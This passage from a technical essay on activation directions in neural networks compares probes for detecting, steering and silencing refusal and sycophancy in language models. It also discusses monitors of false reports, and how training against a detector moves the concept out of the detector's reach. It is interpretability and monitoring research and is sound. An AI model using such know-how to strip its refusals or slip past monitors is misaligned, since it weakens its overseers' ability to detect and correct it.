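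In a 2026 forum post that was not peer-reviewed, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and silencing, using directions from difference of means and from logistic regression. The experiments covered refusal of requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models from four families. The post reports that every direction could steer the models and that detection reached an AUC of at least 0.91. But its results include an AUC of 0.49 for difference of means on Mistral, so the detection claim does not hold in every case. The two methods gave different results for silencing.

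| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silenced | Silenced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Silenced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silenced | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Not silenced | Failed at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

The post attributes the problem to features that happen to accompany the behaviour in the labelled examples, such as formality or sentence length. Suppose harmful requests raise the first entry by 3, and the later layers use only that entry to determine whether the model refuses. In the fitting examples, harmful requests are also longer, which adds 6 to the second entry. Difference of means then gives $(3,6)$. With variance 1 in both entries, this direction has a separation of 6.7 on similar examples, so it detects harmful requests there very well.

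Subtracting $(3,6)$ from a short harmful request at $(3,0)$ moves it to $(0,-6)$, so steering stops the refusal. Silencing removes only the component along $(3,6)$ and leaves $(2.4,-1.2)$. The first entry keeps 80% of its value, so the network probably still refuses.

To find such cases, the researcher removed the direction of greatest variance within the two groups, recomputed the difference of means, and measured the cosine between the new and old directions. The post calls this whitening, but the method deletes one direction without rescaling the rest. On Gemma the cosine was 0.54, and silencing along the new direction cut refusals by 17 points. On Mistral the cosine was only 0.12. For refusal in Llama it was at least 0.92, and the new direction was slightly worse than the old one.

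The post recommends using the corrected direction when the cosine is below 0.80, then checking that silencing changes the behaviour by more than chance. This rule found a working direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other five. But the researcher chose the cutoff after seeing these cases, and many of them share a model or a behaviour. The alarms are also weak evidence, because the rule raises one whenever the chosen direction fails. The post also mistakenly says that difference of means is optimal if both groups have the same covariance, which is enough for Fisher's discriminant but not for difference of means.

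I would not rely on the 0.80 cutoff, but the disagreements on Gemma and on sycophancy are useful counterexamples. If they hold up, neither a high AUC nor successful steering shows that the network normally uses a direction.

A behaviour that survives silencing may still depend on the silenced information, because the network may hold it in another form or rebuild it in later layers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average activation the same with and without a concept, at a middle layer of an image network. The concept was whether a bird stood in front of water or land. At that layer, the original linear detector of the background fell to an AUC of 0.44 and a refitted one reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear detector still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, both linear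 detectors worked again. The network had trained with the erasure in place, so it had time to adapt, unlike a network silenced only after training.

### Whether accurate classifiers find their concept

A classifier may be accurate because it relies on a concept's usual surroundings, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed with classifiers trained on false positives, without any example of the concept. The average cosine between the directions of a concept's ordinary classifier and the one trained on false positives was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that share a setting, had a cosine of 0.44.

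The paper takes the cosine of 0.62 as evidence that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on surroundings, but the experiment's design also raises it. Both classifiers used the same 50 negative pictures. With difference of means, two directions fitted to noise would have a cosine of about 0.5 if they shared their negatives. The second classifier's positives were also pictures that the first had scored highly, which makes the two directions more similar. The second classifier's accuracy is better evidence, because it comes from new pictures that did contain the concept.

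Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose judging a classifier by its accuracy on hard cases, whether its evidence lies in the part of the picture that contains the concept, and its robustness to altered pictures. Classifiers that ignored an object's position, or that used its marked location, generally did better on these measures. The measures test whether a classifier responds to the concept itself, which an operator needs to know before the background changes, but they don't show whether the network uses the concept.

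The operator could use the method by checking the highest-scoring reports in the background and fitting a second detector to the ones found to be honest. If the second detector ranks the confirmed false reports nearly as high as the first does, both detectors are probably detecting the circumstances in which false reports occur.

### Dimensions that read and dimensions that write

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) compared the entries of an activation that reveal a concept with those that make a language model produce it. For each of 175 concepts, they ran about 50 related words through the model one at a time and noted whether each entry was positive or negative. The *reading* entries are those whose sign best distinguishes the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary.

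The *writing* entries come from the model's output layer, which has one weight vector for every word it can produce. Nalagatla and colleagues added up the vectors for a concept's words and kept the sign of each entry of the sum. Across four models, the rankings of entries for reading and for writing correlated at only 0.01 to 0.11.

The interventions also gave different results:

- Reversing the signs of the reading entries lowered the model's scores for the concept's words by 5 to 22 on average. Reversing random entries, or another concept's entries, did nothing.
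- Forcing the reading entries towards their expected signs did not make the model produce the concept.
- Adding the writing pattern inside the attention step produced fluent text about the concept 60 to 77% of the time, as judged by another language model.

The random-entry control makes the first result fairly convincing, because general damage to the activation would have lowered the scores in the control too. The reading entries therefore have some causal role, even though they cannot induce the concept.

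Nalagatla and colleagues overstate a correlation near zero when they call the two sets of entries nearly disjoint. The top fifths of two unrelated rankings still share about a fifth of their members. The two interventions also act at different places in the network, which may explain part of the difference.

This is also not the tilt that Haufe and colleagues described, because the reading score doesn't account for correlations between entries. It compares how often one entry is positive with and without the concept, so it is a difference of means applied to signs and is closer to a pattern than to a filter. The experiment instead compares how a concept appears in activations with what makes the model write about it. An operator needs to know only the first to monitor for false reports, but needs both to prevent them by editing activations.

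### What interventions show about a changed background

The best evidence that a direction can help when the background changes comes from changing how a network trains. Fel and colleagues trained an image network to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures where every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They estimated the background direction by showing each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaging the differences. They then penalised the network whenever its output depended on that direction. On test pictures with all four combinations of bird and background, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

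Fel and colleagues found that difference of means worked better for this purpose than the classifiers they tried, and that results improved steadily as they moved from the filter towards the pattern. This seems to conflict with the Gemma result in the forum post, where the uncorrected difference of means failed. The results probably differ because the bird pictures came in matched pairs that varied in little except the background. When the examples also differ in length or formality, the estimated offset is wrong, and correcting it can help.

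The intervention made the network's answers more robust, but it did not always do the same for the detector. Some penalties left the original background detector with an AUC near 1, while those that gave the most accurate networks drove it towards chance. When Fel and colleagues penalised only the original direction, the background information moved to a new one. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps tracked this change and raised the worst group's accuracy from about 85% to 95%. In their language models, refitting a linear detector after training usually recovered the concept. Anyone who trains a network against a detector should therefore expect to refit the detector afterwards.

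When the network stays the same, interventions do not test the most common kind of shift. In the earlier example where the weights $(1,-1)$ cancel report length, suppose that falsehood adds 3 to the first entry, length has a variance of 9, and each entry has independent noise of variance 0.5. Then suppose that, among new customers, the second entry stops following length but keeps the same variance.

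| Detecting direction | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$, which cancels length | 3.00 (AUC 0.98) | 0.69 (AUC 0.69) |
| $(1,0)$, the concept offset | 0.97 (AUC 0.75) | 0.97 (AUC 0.75) |

After the background changes, falsehood still moves the first entry by the same amount, and the later layers can still use it in the same way. Steering and silencing along the offset could therefore give the same results as before, even though the detector has lost most of its separation. The problem would show up in unlabelled reports, because the variance of the background scores rises from 1 to 19. Refitting the covariance would then restore the separation to 0.97.

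Conversely, a direction may fail every silencing test and still make a good monitor, if the network computes something that accompanies falsehood but never uses it. Haufe and colleagues make the same distinction between two medical uses. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to decode brain activity accurately, whereas a surgeon deciding where to cut has to know where the activity comes from. A monitor only has to detect falsehood accurately on the current background. Claiming that the network represents its report as false requires evidence that the direction tracks falsehood rather than things that usually accompany it, and claiming that the network acts on that representation also requires an intervention.

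The operator would learn more about shift by editing the reports themselves than by editing activations. Pahde and colleagues edited inputs in this way, using timestamps. The operator could take honest reports from the new customers, make one claim in each report false, and measure how much the score rises. If the average rise is close to 1, the response constraint still holds for these edits, and if it is close to 0, the concept offset has probably changed. The operator can run this test without discovering new misconduct, but an inserted false sentence may not produce the same activations as one the network wrote.
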